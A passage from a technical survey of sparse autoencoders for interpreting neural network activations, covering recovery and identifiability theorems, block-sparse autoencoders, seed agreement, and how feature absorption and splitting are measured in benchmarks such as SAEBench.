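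Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. On text like the SAE's training data, there were no violations in about 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 sufficiently active latents. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and on activations from other layers. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for "as" or "like" did. The lack of violations on the training-like text fits the theory, but pairs pass the test easily, because a single strong firing of the child without its parent can widen the interval enough to satisfy the condition.

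The condition for the $\ell_1$ norm explains why separate parent and child latents are unstable under that norm. A tree norm would have a different condition, which Dorrell does not derive.

### One feature and one block

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a recovery result for blocks of latents that covers learned atoms. When block $k$ of their SASA autoencoder is active, it maps an activation $h$ to $W_k h$, where $W_k = D_k E_k$ is the product of the block's decoder and encoder matrices. Training minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_k \|W_k\|_*$. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so this term penalizes each direction a block uses.

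Their Theorem 3 makes the following assumptions:

- The data contain a single feature and no noise. Its activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace $V$ of dimension $d \ge 2$.
- Each block has at least $d$ latents, and exactly one block is active at a time.
- The weight satisfies $0 < \lambda < t^2/d$.

Every global minimiser then sends almost every activation to the same block, whose map is

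$$W = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda d}{2t^2}\right) P_V ,$$

where $P_V$ is the projection onto $V$. The block spans the whole feature and shrinks its reconstruction slightly. The proof has five steps:

1. The gate divides the sphere into regions, one for each block. Let $M_k$ be the average of $hh^\top$ over all inputs, counting inputs outside region $k$ as zero. These matrices add up to $(t^2/d)P_V$, so none has an eigenvalue above $t^2/d$.
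2. It follows that $\mathrm{tr}(W_k M_k) \le (t^2/d)\,\|W_k\|_*$. Summed over the blocks, this makes the penalty at least $\lambda d/t^2$ times the average inner product between an input and its reconstruction.
3. Putting this into the loss and completing the square gives a lower bound of $\lambda d - \lambda^2 d^2/(4t^2)$ for every possible encoder and decoder.
4. A single block with the map above reaches the bound.
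5. If two blocks each received a positive share of the inputs, each region would contain variation in all $d$ directions. The largest eigenvalue of each $M_k$ would then be strictly below $t^2/d$, the inequality in step 2 would be strict, and the loss would exceed the bound.

For a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, representing the circle with a single block gives a loss of 0.19. If two blocks each cover two opposite quarters of the circle, the loss is at least 0.33, because each block needs both directions and the penalty applies to each in full. Without the nuclear norm, both arrangements reconstruct the circle perfectly and have zero loss. In this theorem, the nuclear norm therefore stops the feature from splitting across blocks, which selecting latents in blocks does not do by itself.

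The theorem identifies the block's map but not its atoms, which can be any basis of $V$ if the block has exactly $d$ latents. It does not cover the case where the encoder must pick several correct blocks because many features are present at once, as in real activations. Dalili and Mahdavi leave this case to future work. The result also concerns only global minimisers, which gradient descent may not reach. Because the data contain only one feature, the theorem cannot show whether a parent and child would share a block, occupy two, or absorb one another.

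Theorem 4 gives a sample size. Let $n$ be the dimension of the activations. With probability at least $1 - \eta$, the estimated subspace comes within $\varepsilon$ of every value of the feature if the number of activations $T$ satisfies

$$T \ge 128\, d^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{2n}{\eta}\right) \frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The estimate here is the span of the first $d$ principal components of isolated samples, not the output of a trained SASA. Dalili and Mahdavi compare it with the number of samples needed to reach every atom of a split dictionary. If the dictionary has $N$ atoms and uses one at a time, then for each atom to receive at least one activation with the same probability, $T$ must be at least

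$$(N-1)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N(1-\eta)}{\eta}\right).$$

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take the longest to find.

Blocks need fewer activations than a split dictionary only when the feature has high dimension. Take 768-dimensional activations, an error of 10% and $\eta = 0.05$. For a circle, Theorem 4's guarantee needs about 530,000 activations, while filling the 16 atoms of a split dictionary takes at least 86. For a 16-dimensional feature, the guarantee needs about 34 million activations, while a split dictionary needs at least $5 \times 10^{15}$ atoms and even more activations to fill them. An SAE that can use several atoms at a time needs far fewer atoms. Theorem 4 is also very loose in its own setting, because without noise any $d$ linearly independent activations span the subspace exactly.

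### When two training runs must agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces the goal of recovering the true dictionary with one researchers can measure. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same atoms and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents.

Two encoders can share the same dictionary and still activate different latents for the same input. Their Theorem 3.2 gives an example in which the dictionary has two perpendicular atoms and two other atoms in the same plane. Either pair can represent every point in the plane, so the encoders can use different pairs and reconstruct equally well.

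Their positive result, Theorem 3.6, rests on four assumptions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with a squared error of at most $\epsilon$.
- Atoms that occur together are distinct enough. Take the latents active on either of two random inputs. For every code $z$ that uses only these latents, $\|Dz\|_2^2$ must lie between $(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2$ and $(1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2$.
- Supports vary. For every latent, two random inputs have a positive probability of sharing that latent and no other. For every pair of latents, two random inputs can also have entirely different supports, with one latent of the pair in each.
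- Values vary. Among inputs with the same support, the codes fill a region with positive volume instead of lying on a thin slice.

The atoms and codes of the two SAEs then agree up to an error that goes to zero with $\epsilon$. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that the last assumption was originally too weak. The version above is corrected.

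The second assumption is the length-preserving condition from the previous section, applied only to observed supports. This restriction makes the condition measurable, and Nelson and colleagues turn it into a training penalty that pushes the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$ toward 1, where $D_S$ contains the atoms with the $2k$ largest scores on an input.

The assumption on supports rules out strict hierarchies. If the "short" latent fires only together with the "starts with S" latent, any two inputs that activate the first also activate the second. A tree rule produces such patterns, and in a single tree any two nonempty supports share the root, so the theorem cannot apply to an SAE that uses this rule. An absorbed code can meet the assumption, because the general latent stays off when the specific one fires. The theorem may therefore guarantee that two runs agree on an absorbed dictionary.

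### Selecting latents with an adaptive penalty

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, address dead latents, which never fire. They adapt the adaptive elastic net, a regression method that combines a weighted $\ell_1$ penalty with a squared $\ell_2$ penalty:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2 .$$

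The weight $w_i$ falls as the running average of latent $i$'s activity rises, so the penalty is smaller for latents that fire regularly than for those that rarely fire.

Their selection theorem assumes that every latent actually used has an average activity above some positive constant, and that the atoms change slowly enough for the running averages to converge to those of the ideal code. It also requires $\lambda_1 w_i$ to go to zero for used latents and to infinity for the others. Under these assumptions, the method identifies the set of latents that are ever used, and its codes converge to the ideal code without $\ell_1$ shrinkage. The theorem does not require the irrepresentable condition of the previous section.

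This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Its second assumption, that the ideal averages separate used latents from unused ones, is already most of the conclusion. The theorem treats the atoms as nearly fixed and does not show that they are correct. It also covers only the selection of latents for the whole dataset, not for each input. A parent latent that is absorbed on some inputs still fires on others, so it would count as correctly selected.

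The weights may still discourage absorption, because a specific latent usually fires less than a general one and so has a larger weight. On the input $p + c$, the weighted $\ell_1$ penalty is $w_P + w_C$ for the separate code and $\sqrt{2}\,w_C$ for the fully absorbed code. With the exponent that Chaudhry and colleagues use, the separate code has the lower penalty once the parent's average activity is about six times the child's. But partial absorption still lowers the penalty, as it does under the tree norm.

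On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 128 active, the method left 39% of latents dead, compared with 80% for TopK, but explained variance was also lower, at 0.47 compared with 0.66. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it left fewer dead latents than TopK at an L0 of about 32 but more at about 16. The TopK baseline was trained without the auxiliary loss that usually revives dead latents, which favours the new method in this comparison. Chaudhry and colleagues focused on reconstruction and latent use in these experiments, not on absorption or agreement between seeds.

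### The amortisation gap

Many of these theorems, including Dorrell's and the selection theorem, concern codes that minimise a loss separately for each input. Replacing that optimisation with a one-pass encoder is called amortisation, and the amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's result and the optimum.

A single encoder pass can select the wrong latents when atoms overlap. In the earlier example, an inactive atom has a cosine of 0.6 with both $p$ and $c$. If the encoder scores latents by their atoms' inner products with the input $p + c$, the inactive latent scores 1.2 and the two correct ones score 1. The correct code reconstructs the input exactly, but the encoder must account for the overlaps to find it. Learned encoder weights can reduce such errors but cannot remove them for every combination of active latents.

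Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the $\ell_1$ penalty makes the problem worse, because when active atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can sharply change the best code. With their squared $\ell_2$ term, the best codes for two activations a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $r/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$. This limit is loose at their setting of $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, where it allows the code to move about 35 times as far as the input.

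Nelson and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data built from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs from different seeds and measured the overlap between their supports, defined as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. With AbsTopK encoders, which allow negative values, matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.94, but the support overlap was only 0.49. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the single-atom version of the greedy algorithm in the previous section, reached an overlap of 0.91 on the same dictionaries, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. An encoder that repeats its selection five times, with a learned correction for the latents already chosen, raised the overlap to 0.997 and nearly eliminated the reconstruction error.

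The result was the opposite on real activations from Pythia-160M and DINOv2, where supports from the one-pass encoders agreed better than those from matching pursuit. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the worst agreement, so closing the amortisation gap is not enough to make the codes reproducible on real models. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training settles in different local minima, and add that dictionaries of 4,096 atoms may be too small for these activations.

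### Agreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a different latent in another, maximising the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in one SAE were not shared with any of the other eight.

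Agreement fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. This helps explain the much higher agreement that Shi and colleagues reported for small dictionaries. On GPT-2, agreement was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Some of the unshared latents are meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its firing well, but its cosine similarity with the latent matched to it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between runs, since agreement rose under conditions that usually increase absorption.

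Nelson and colleagues tested whether their changes improve agreement. The "conditioned" SAE in the table combines AbsTopK with their penalty on overlapping atoms. All SAEs have 4,096 latents with 40 active.

| SAE | Pythia-160M: cosine of atoms | Pythia-160M: overlap of supports | DINOv2: cosine of atoms | DINOv2: overlap of supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
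| Conditioned | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Conditioned, five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

For codes with 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40 means they share about 23 latents, and 0.63 means they share about 31. On Pythia-160M, most of the improvement came from allowing negative values, and the penalty on overlapping atoms then reversed part of it. On DINOv2, the penalty produced the gain. Neither change restricts which latents may be active together.

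Ordered SAEs do impose a structure, with mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' first synthetic setting, with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was 0.81 for the ordered SAE, 0.48 for TopK, and 0.50 for a Matryoshka SAE, which trains a few nested dictionaries of fixed sizes instead of one for every latent. In a second synthetic setting, the ordered SAE was about as consistent as the alternatives.

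Ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B with different seeds, placed matching latents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Their early latents also matched better across seeds than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but their dictionaries as a whole matched less well. Wang and colleagues suspect that later latents receive too little training. When they trained two ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M with the same seed but different text, the order of latents was almost identical, which fits the idea that many latents had barely moved from their initial values.

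A test of whether blocks agree would need to compare the angles between their subspaces instead of matching single atoms, because a block's atoms can rotate without changing the loss.

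## How splitting and absorption are measured

Researchers have to test a trained SAE for splitting and absorption, because no theorem in the previous sections guarantees that it is free of either. They need a concept whose presence they can check without a list of the model's features. First-letter spelling is suitable because anyone can see that "short" begins with S, and beginning with a given letter is a general property shared by many specific words. Most published absorption figures come from this task.

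### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues built the test from vocabulary tokens that contain only English letters, apart from an optional leading space. Their prompts list a few words with their first letters, then give a new word, and the team records the activation at that word. They train probes on 80% of the tokens and score the SAE on the rest. The test has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter. Its direction stands in for the model's own feature.
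2. Find the letter's main latents by k-sparse probing, which means training a classifier on only $k$ latents. A logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty ranks the latents. The best one is always a main latent, and the next one joins it if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is off.
4. On each of these tokens, estimate how far zeroing each latent lowers the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters. The token counts as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its atom has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

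The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. On "short", the word's own latent had an effect above 6, and every other latent's effect was well below 0.5.

The splitting score is the number of main latents per letter. When a Gemma Scope SAE split L into a lowercase latent and a capital latent, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues consider such a split harmless, since an analyst can easily find both halves. The score can't show whether a split follows a distinction the model itself makes.

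The 0.03 threshold also separates splitting from absorption. Suppose the main latent detects 80% of a letter's words with no false positives, giving an F1 of 0.89. A second latent must detect another 5% or so of the letter's words to raise F1 by 0.03. A latent that adds less than that, such as one for a single word, can only count as an absorber.

This version of the test probably underestimates absorption, because it misses tokens on which several latents share the parent's direction and tokens on which a main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the spelling information to the position where it will write the answer, so zeroing a latent at the original word no longer has any effect.

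### Full and fractional absorption

Karvonen and colleagues removed the layer limit in SAEBench by measuring what each latent adds to the reconstruction instead of what happens when it is zeroed. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. A latent with value $z_i$ and atom $d_i$ contributes $s_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$. If $M$ is the set of main latents and $A$ the set of absorbing latents, the absorption fraction for a token is

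$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} s_i}{\sum_{i \in A} s_i + \sum_{i \in M} s_i} .$$

The fraction is zero if the main latents supply as much of the direction as the activation $x$ contains, an amount given by $x \cdot p$. The benchmark averages the fraction over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and reports one minus the average so that higher scores are better.

Full absorption is a yes-or-no result for each token. In Dalili and Mahdavi's version, a token counts as fully absorbed when every main latent is off and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of $x \cdot p$. *AdaptiveK* (2025), a paper on SAEs that adjust their sparsity to the input's complexity, also reports the full-absorption rate for each letter separately from the absorption fraction.

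In this example with invented numbers, $x \cdot p = 10$ for each activation. On "short", the S latent is off, and the "short" latent fires at 60 with a cosine of 0.12, so it contributes 7.2. On "small", the S latent fires at 5 with a cosine of 0.6, so it contributes 3, and the "small" latent contributes 5.4. On "sand", the S latent contributes 9. Unrelated latents with cosines of 0.05 add 0.8 on each word.

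| Token | Main latent | Word latent | Unrelated latents | Fraction, no thresholds | Fraction, with thresholds | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 0 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| "small" | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.64 | no |
| "sand" | 9.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 | no |
| Average | | | | 0.59 | 0.55 | 33% |

The sixth column uses the thresholds of Dalili and Mahdavi, who count at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, and require them to contribute at least 40% of $x \cdot p$ together. Karvonen and colleagues list settings with no minimum cosine or share, so every latent with a positive contribution counts. Zhu and colleagues describe the same benchmark with minimums of 0.025 for the cosine and 40% for the share. Absorption figures from different papers are comparable only if the settings match.

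Without a minimum cosine, chance overlaps with $p$ can add up. If 120 active latents had random directions in 768 dimensions, about 60 would have a positive cosine with $p$, averaging 0.029, and together they would contribute about 1.7 times the value of a typical latent. The other 60 would roughly cancel this in the reconstruction, but the fraction excludes negative contributions.

Both measures detect gaps in when a latent fires, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from structural absorption.

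The projection method also provides no evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post by kubadvorak, compares the two methods on another property, whether a word is capitalized. The projection method found a single dominant substitute latent on 12% of the tokens tested, compared with 3% for random directions. The zeroing method found none among 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B and none among 273 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalization question correctly 91% of the time, so inability to do the task does not explain the result.

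The post covers one adequately sampled property and one family of SAEs, and the 12% is only slightly above chance. It also reports that, on first letters, the rate from zeroing rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection score stayed near 60%. A low rate from zeroing may therefore mean only that the model is bad at the task. The zeroing result is more relevant to tracing how the model computes its answer, but a gap matters to anyone who wants a latent to detect a concept, whether or not the model uses the substitute.

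### The other tests in SAEBench

SAEBench applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The table shows what we can learn from each metric about whether an SAE is faithful.

| Test | Procedure | Evidence for faithfulness | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicts text | The code keeps information that the model uses | Individual latents may be meaningless |
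| Sparse probing | Classify texts by language, profession or topic from a few latents | Some latent tracks a known concept | Averaging over a text hides gaps on single tokens |
| Automated interpretation | A language model describes a latent, then predicts where it fires | The latent follows a pattern that words can describe | Few test texts contain missed cases |
| RAVEL | Transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check which facts change | Latents separate attributes such as country and language | Changing a few latents may be enough even if many carry the concept |
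| Unlearning | Force latents for hazardous biology to negative values and test the model's knowledge | Latents affect the targeted knowledge | Same as for RAVEL |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero the latents for an unwanted cue, such as gender, in a classifier of professions | A small set of latents holds the whole concept | Unreliable scores |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents for one class and compare the damage across classes | Different latents hold different concepts | Unreliable scores |
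| First-letter absorption | Measure how much of a letter's direction comes from other latents | The main latents fire wherever the feature is present | Covers one kind of concept |

Automated interpretation is especially weak evidence against absorption. For each latent, the judge is given four texts on which the latent fires and ten random texts. A random text will seldom contain "short", so the S latent's failure to fire on that word hardly affects its score. A judge that always predicted "does not fire" would also be right on about ten of the fourteen texts, or 71%, so a score of 84% is only about 13 percentage points above that baseline.

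Good reconstruction does not predict good results on other measures. For example, Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, reconstructed better than SAEs with a gradually changing sparsity penalty but had more absorption. Rankings also depend on the model. Nested dictionaries had an advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less clearly. None of the eight tests compares training runs, so recurrence across runs has to be measured separately.

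### How reliable the benchmark is

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audits the general quality metrics in SAEBench, together with a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit has three parts:

- Repeated scoring. Five runs of each test on the same Gemma Scope SAE, with different random seeds, show how much of a score is noise.
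- Scoring during training. A useful metric should generally improve as an SAE trains, and should distinguish SAEs that differ.
- Comparison with known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations and compared their scores with how well their atoms matched the true directions.

The table gives some of the results. The third column shows the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise. The last column shows the score's rank correlation with how well the atoms match the true features, counting only features common enough that the dictionary should have room for them.

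| Metric | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
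| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as SAEs trained. With 10 latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation with the true match. Its apparently good result with 500 is misleading, because the correlation was even higher, at +0.71, on features the dictionary had no room for.

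Sparse probing did best, but it distinguishes poorly between the better SAEs. Probes using 16 latents classified single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Small design changes were hard to detect with any test. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE type with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

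The audit does not cover absorption, the metric that matters most for structured penalties. Chanin treats absorption as a diagnosis of one failure instead of a measure of general quality. Dalili and Mahdavi provide some evidence of how noisy the metric is by reporting the spread over three seeds. For TopK SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, first-letter absorption was 22% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On ten concept families such as months and colours, it was 53% with a standard deviation of 18 points. With three runs, the standard error of the second average is about 10 points, so a modest difference between methods could be chance.

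### Scoring blocks and trees

The first-letter test relies on the assumption that latents are interpreted individually. When they are interpreted in blocks, the score depends on whether the tester counts individual latents or whole blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi score concept families by the whole block's contribution, $D_g z_g \cdot p$, but score first letters latent by latent.

The choice can reverse the result. Take a block that covers a parent direction $p$ and a perpendicular child direction $c$, and suppose the child is present in 4% of the parent's cases. All three sets of atoms below reconstruct both inputs perfectly:

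| Atoms in the block | Fraction on input $p$ | Fraction on input $p + c$ | Average, latent by latent | Average, whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |

Rotating the atoms in the first row gives the second row. The rotation doesn't change a group norm, but it raises the latent-by-latent score from 0 to 0.48. In the third row the child has absorbed the parent, but the average score is only 0.04 because the child is rare. A latent-by-latent score can therefore be higher for a harmless rotation than for real absorption.

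Scoring the whole block removes this problem but also gives the absorbed pair a perfect score. That is reasonable if the analyst only wants to know that something in the block's subspace is present, but it is misleading if they need to tell "starts with S" from "short". If a single block contained every latent, the score could never show absorption, because no latent outside the block could absorb the parent.

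Whole-block scores may therefore improve with block size for reasons unrelated to the features. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 120, family absorption fell from 51% to 36%, 26% and 5% as blocks grew from two latents to four, six and eight. First-letter absorption, scored latent by latent, stayed between 12% and 15%. Larger blocks may keep concept families together better, but the scoring rule also makes their scores look better. Sorting an ordinary SAE's trained latents into blocks of the same size and scoring them by the same rule could help separate the two effects.

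A second test can show whether a block preserves the distinctions within a family. Dalili and Mahdavi select a block that detects a family such as weekdays, then train a linear classifier on its values to predict which weekday is present. For ordinary SAEs, they allow up to six latents, the size of one block. A linear classifier can undo a rotation, so this test largely avoids the problem in the second row, but a block can score well even if no single latent represents Monday.

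*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading a block in two parts. The block's norm shows how strongly the concept is present, and the principal components of its contributions give axes for the variation within the concept. These axes do not depend on how training happened to rotate the block, but they follow the directions of greatest variance, which need not match a parent feature and its child.

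Tree-structured SAEs can still be measured one latent at a time, but they create a different problem. Full absorption requires every main latent to be off, which Dalili and Mahdavi define as a value below $10^{-8}$. A parent latent at 0.01, enough to satisfy a tree gate, does not count as off. A tree-structured SAE could therefore have a full absorption score close to zero by construction, so its fractional absorption score is more informative.

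### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A code with 20 active blocks of six latents has 120 active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi compare it with ordinary SAEs that also have 120, so both codes have the same number of values. The ordinary SAE is still less constrained because it can activate any 120 latents. Matching on active units would instead compare the 20 blocks with 20 single latents, giving the block code six times as many values. A tree raises the same issue because active ancestors count toward the limit on active latents, leaving room for fewer separate concepts.

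Neither way of matching SAEs is neutral, and the result of a comparison can depend on the L0 chosen. On the first-letter task, Dalili and Mahdavi's block method had more absorption than BatchTopK at an L0 of 60 but less at 120. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200.

Training details can also differ. In the GPT-2 comparison, the block method received normalized inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, and the ordinary SAEs received neither. *AdaptiveK* compares its absorption scores with those of SAEs trained on 2,000 times as much data. A fair comparison would use:

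- the same activations, number of training tokens, input processing and number of atoms
- several budgets, with results plotted against both active latents and active blocks
- equal reconstruction error, or a full curve of absorption against error
- the same absorption thresholds, with scores for single latents and for blocks of equal size in every method
- several training seeds

Equal reconstruction matters because a dictionary can lower its absorption score by failing to represent specific features. If the "short" latent disappears, it can no longer absorb the "starts with S" feature. The code would then lack the information that distinguishes "short" from other words, and only a reconstruction or member-prediction test would reveal the loss.

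### Tests with known features

Synthetic data let researchers check a dictionary against the features that generated its inputs. Chanin's audit used SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 16,384 features with random directions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees in which each parent has four children, down to a depth of three. A child occurs only with its parent, and siblings never occur together.

The benchmark scores atoms and firing separately. One score pairs each atom with a true direction and averages the cosine similarities. The other matches each latent to a feature and computes the F1 score of its firing, which detects absorption directly. Suppose a parent feature has four equally common children, exactly one of which is present whenever the parent is. If the parent latent never fires when one particular child is present, it fires in at most 75% of the parent's cases, and its F1 is at most 0.86.

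Features with several dimensions need another method. In their synthetic experiment with known subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi count the units that represent each feature. For TopK, these are the atoms that supply 90% of the contributions within the feature's subspace. For blocks, they are the blocks whose atoms together span 90% of that subspace. The block count depends only on the dictionary, so it does not show whether those blocks fire on the right inputs.

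Fel and colleagues generate data by summing points from circles, spheres, doughnut-shaped surfaces and single directions. They match each shape to the block whose firing best predicts its presence, then measure how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructs. The score again depends on the unit being scored. One atom spans a line, which can explain at most half the variance of a circle whose points are evenly spread, so an SAE scored one atom at a time cannot do well on circles. The data also satisfy the assumption behind block methods, that activations are sums of points from low-dimensional shapes. Success on this data shows that a method works if the assumption is true, but doesn't show whether language models satisfy it.

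### Choosing a block size by description length

Reconstruction cannot settle how large blocks should be. In Fel and colleagues' experiments it improved whenever they used more blocks, allowed more to be active, or made them larger. They turn instead to minimum description length, the principle that the best description of data is the one that takes the fewest bits. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active, the number of bits needed per activation is

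$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{values}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

The terms cover which blocks are active, their values, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose description length is divided among the $N$ activations. The last term rules out a dictionary with one atom per activation, because that dictionary would be as long as the data.

Larger blocks reduce the bits needed to identify active latents but increase the bits needed for their values. Suppose each value takes 6 bits and the residual is the same for every code. With 4,096 blocks of six latents, identifying 20 active blocks takes 179 bits and encoding their 120 values takes 720, or 899 in total. If all 120 values are needed, an ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents uses about 1,810 bits. If only two latents per active block are needed, the ordinary SAE encodes just those 40 and uses about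 664 bits. With three per block it uses about 963, so blocks of six save bits only if roughly half or more of the latents in each active block are needed.

Fel and colleagues decided how much error to tolerate by degrading the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until simple classifiers trained on them began to fail. Performance on image classification and segmentation (assigning each part of an image to an object) hardly dropped until explained variance fell below about 80%, but estimating depth required about 90%. At the 80% level, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single latents for every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and the best block size was between two and four. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

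These figures are for image patches, and language models may need different block sizes. An average of three also hides variation, since some features may need one dimension and others many. Most importantly, a short description is not necessarily faithful. In the SAE with 24,576 latents and 120 active, absorbing a parent into its child means one fewer latent to identify and one fewer value to send, which saves about 14 bits on every input that contains both. Description length is a reasonable way to choose a block size, but it rewards absorption just as a penalty on single latents does.

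## Blocks of latents: group sparsity on model activations

Block methods assume that some of a model's features span a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace. A block of latents that switch on and off together could represent such a feature as one unit, whereas an ordinary SAE uses many separate latents. Several teams tested this idea in 2026 on language, vision and robot models. But a block has more capacity than a single latent, so it can score better even if the dictionary has learned nothing new from grouping.

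### Features that trace curves and surfaces

In Mistral-7B, the activations for month names form a ring, as do those for weekdays. A ring is an example of a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. A curved manifold can still fit inside a low-dimensional subspace, so a block of a few atoms might represent all of it.

The clearest case is InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Fel and colleagues presented synthetic curves at every angle and found that each neuron, and each latent of a TopK SAE, fired only within a narrow range of angles. One block of 16 latents fired at all angles, and its contribution to the reconstruction traced a closed loop as the curve turned. In the plane that held 59% of the variance, the loop went round once per full turn of the curve. In another plane, which held 18%, it went round twice, so curves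 half a turn apart landed on the same point. This fits an older observation that some curve neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees.

Evidence from language models is less direct. Dalili and Mahdavi recorded GPT-2 activations on template sentences and found that 14 of 768 principal components held 90% of the variance for sentences about dates, and 33 did for sentences about places. These counts may be too low for natural text because using few templates limits how much the activations can vary.

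They also grouped the atoms of published SAEs into clusters with similar directions and counted the dimensions needed for 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 atoms per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. Hierarchy could explain part of this excess. Ten child atoms that had all absorbed the same parent, and were otherwise perpendicular, would need eight dimensions by this measure, or 1.25 atoms per dimension.

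Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied how SAEs represent such shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, summarise the three outcomes they distinguish:

- In compact capture, a small fixed set of atoms represents the whole shape, and only their values change from point to point.
- In shattering, different atoms cover different local regions.
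- In dilution, changing and overlapping sets of atoms represent the shape redundantly.

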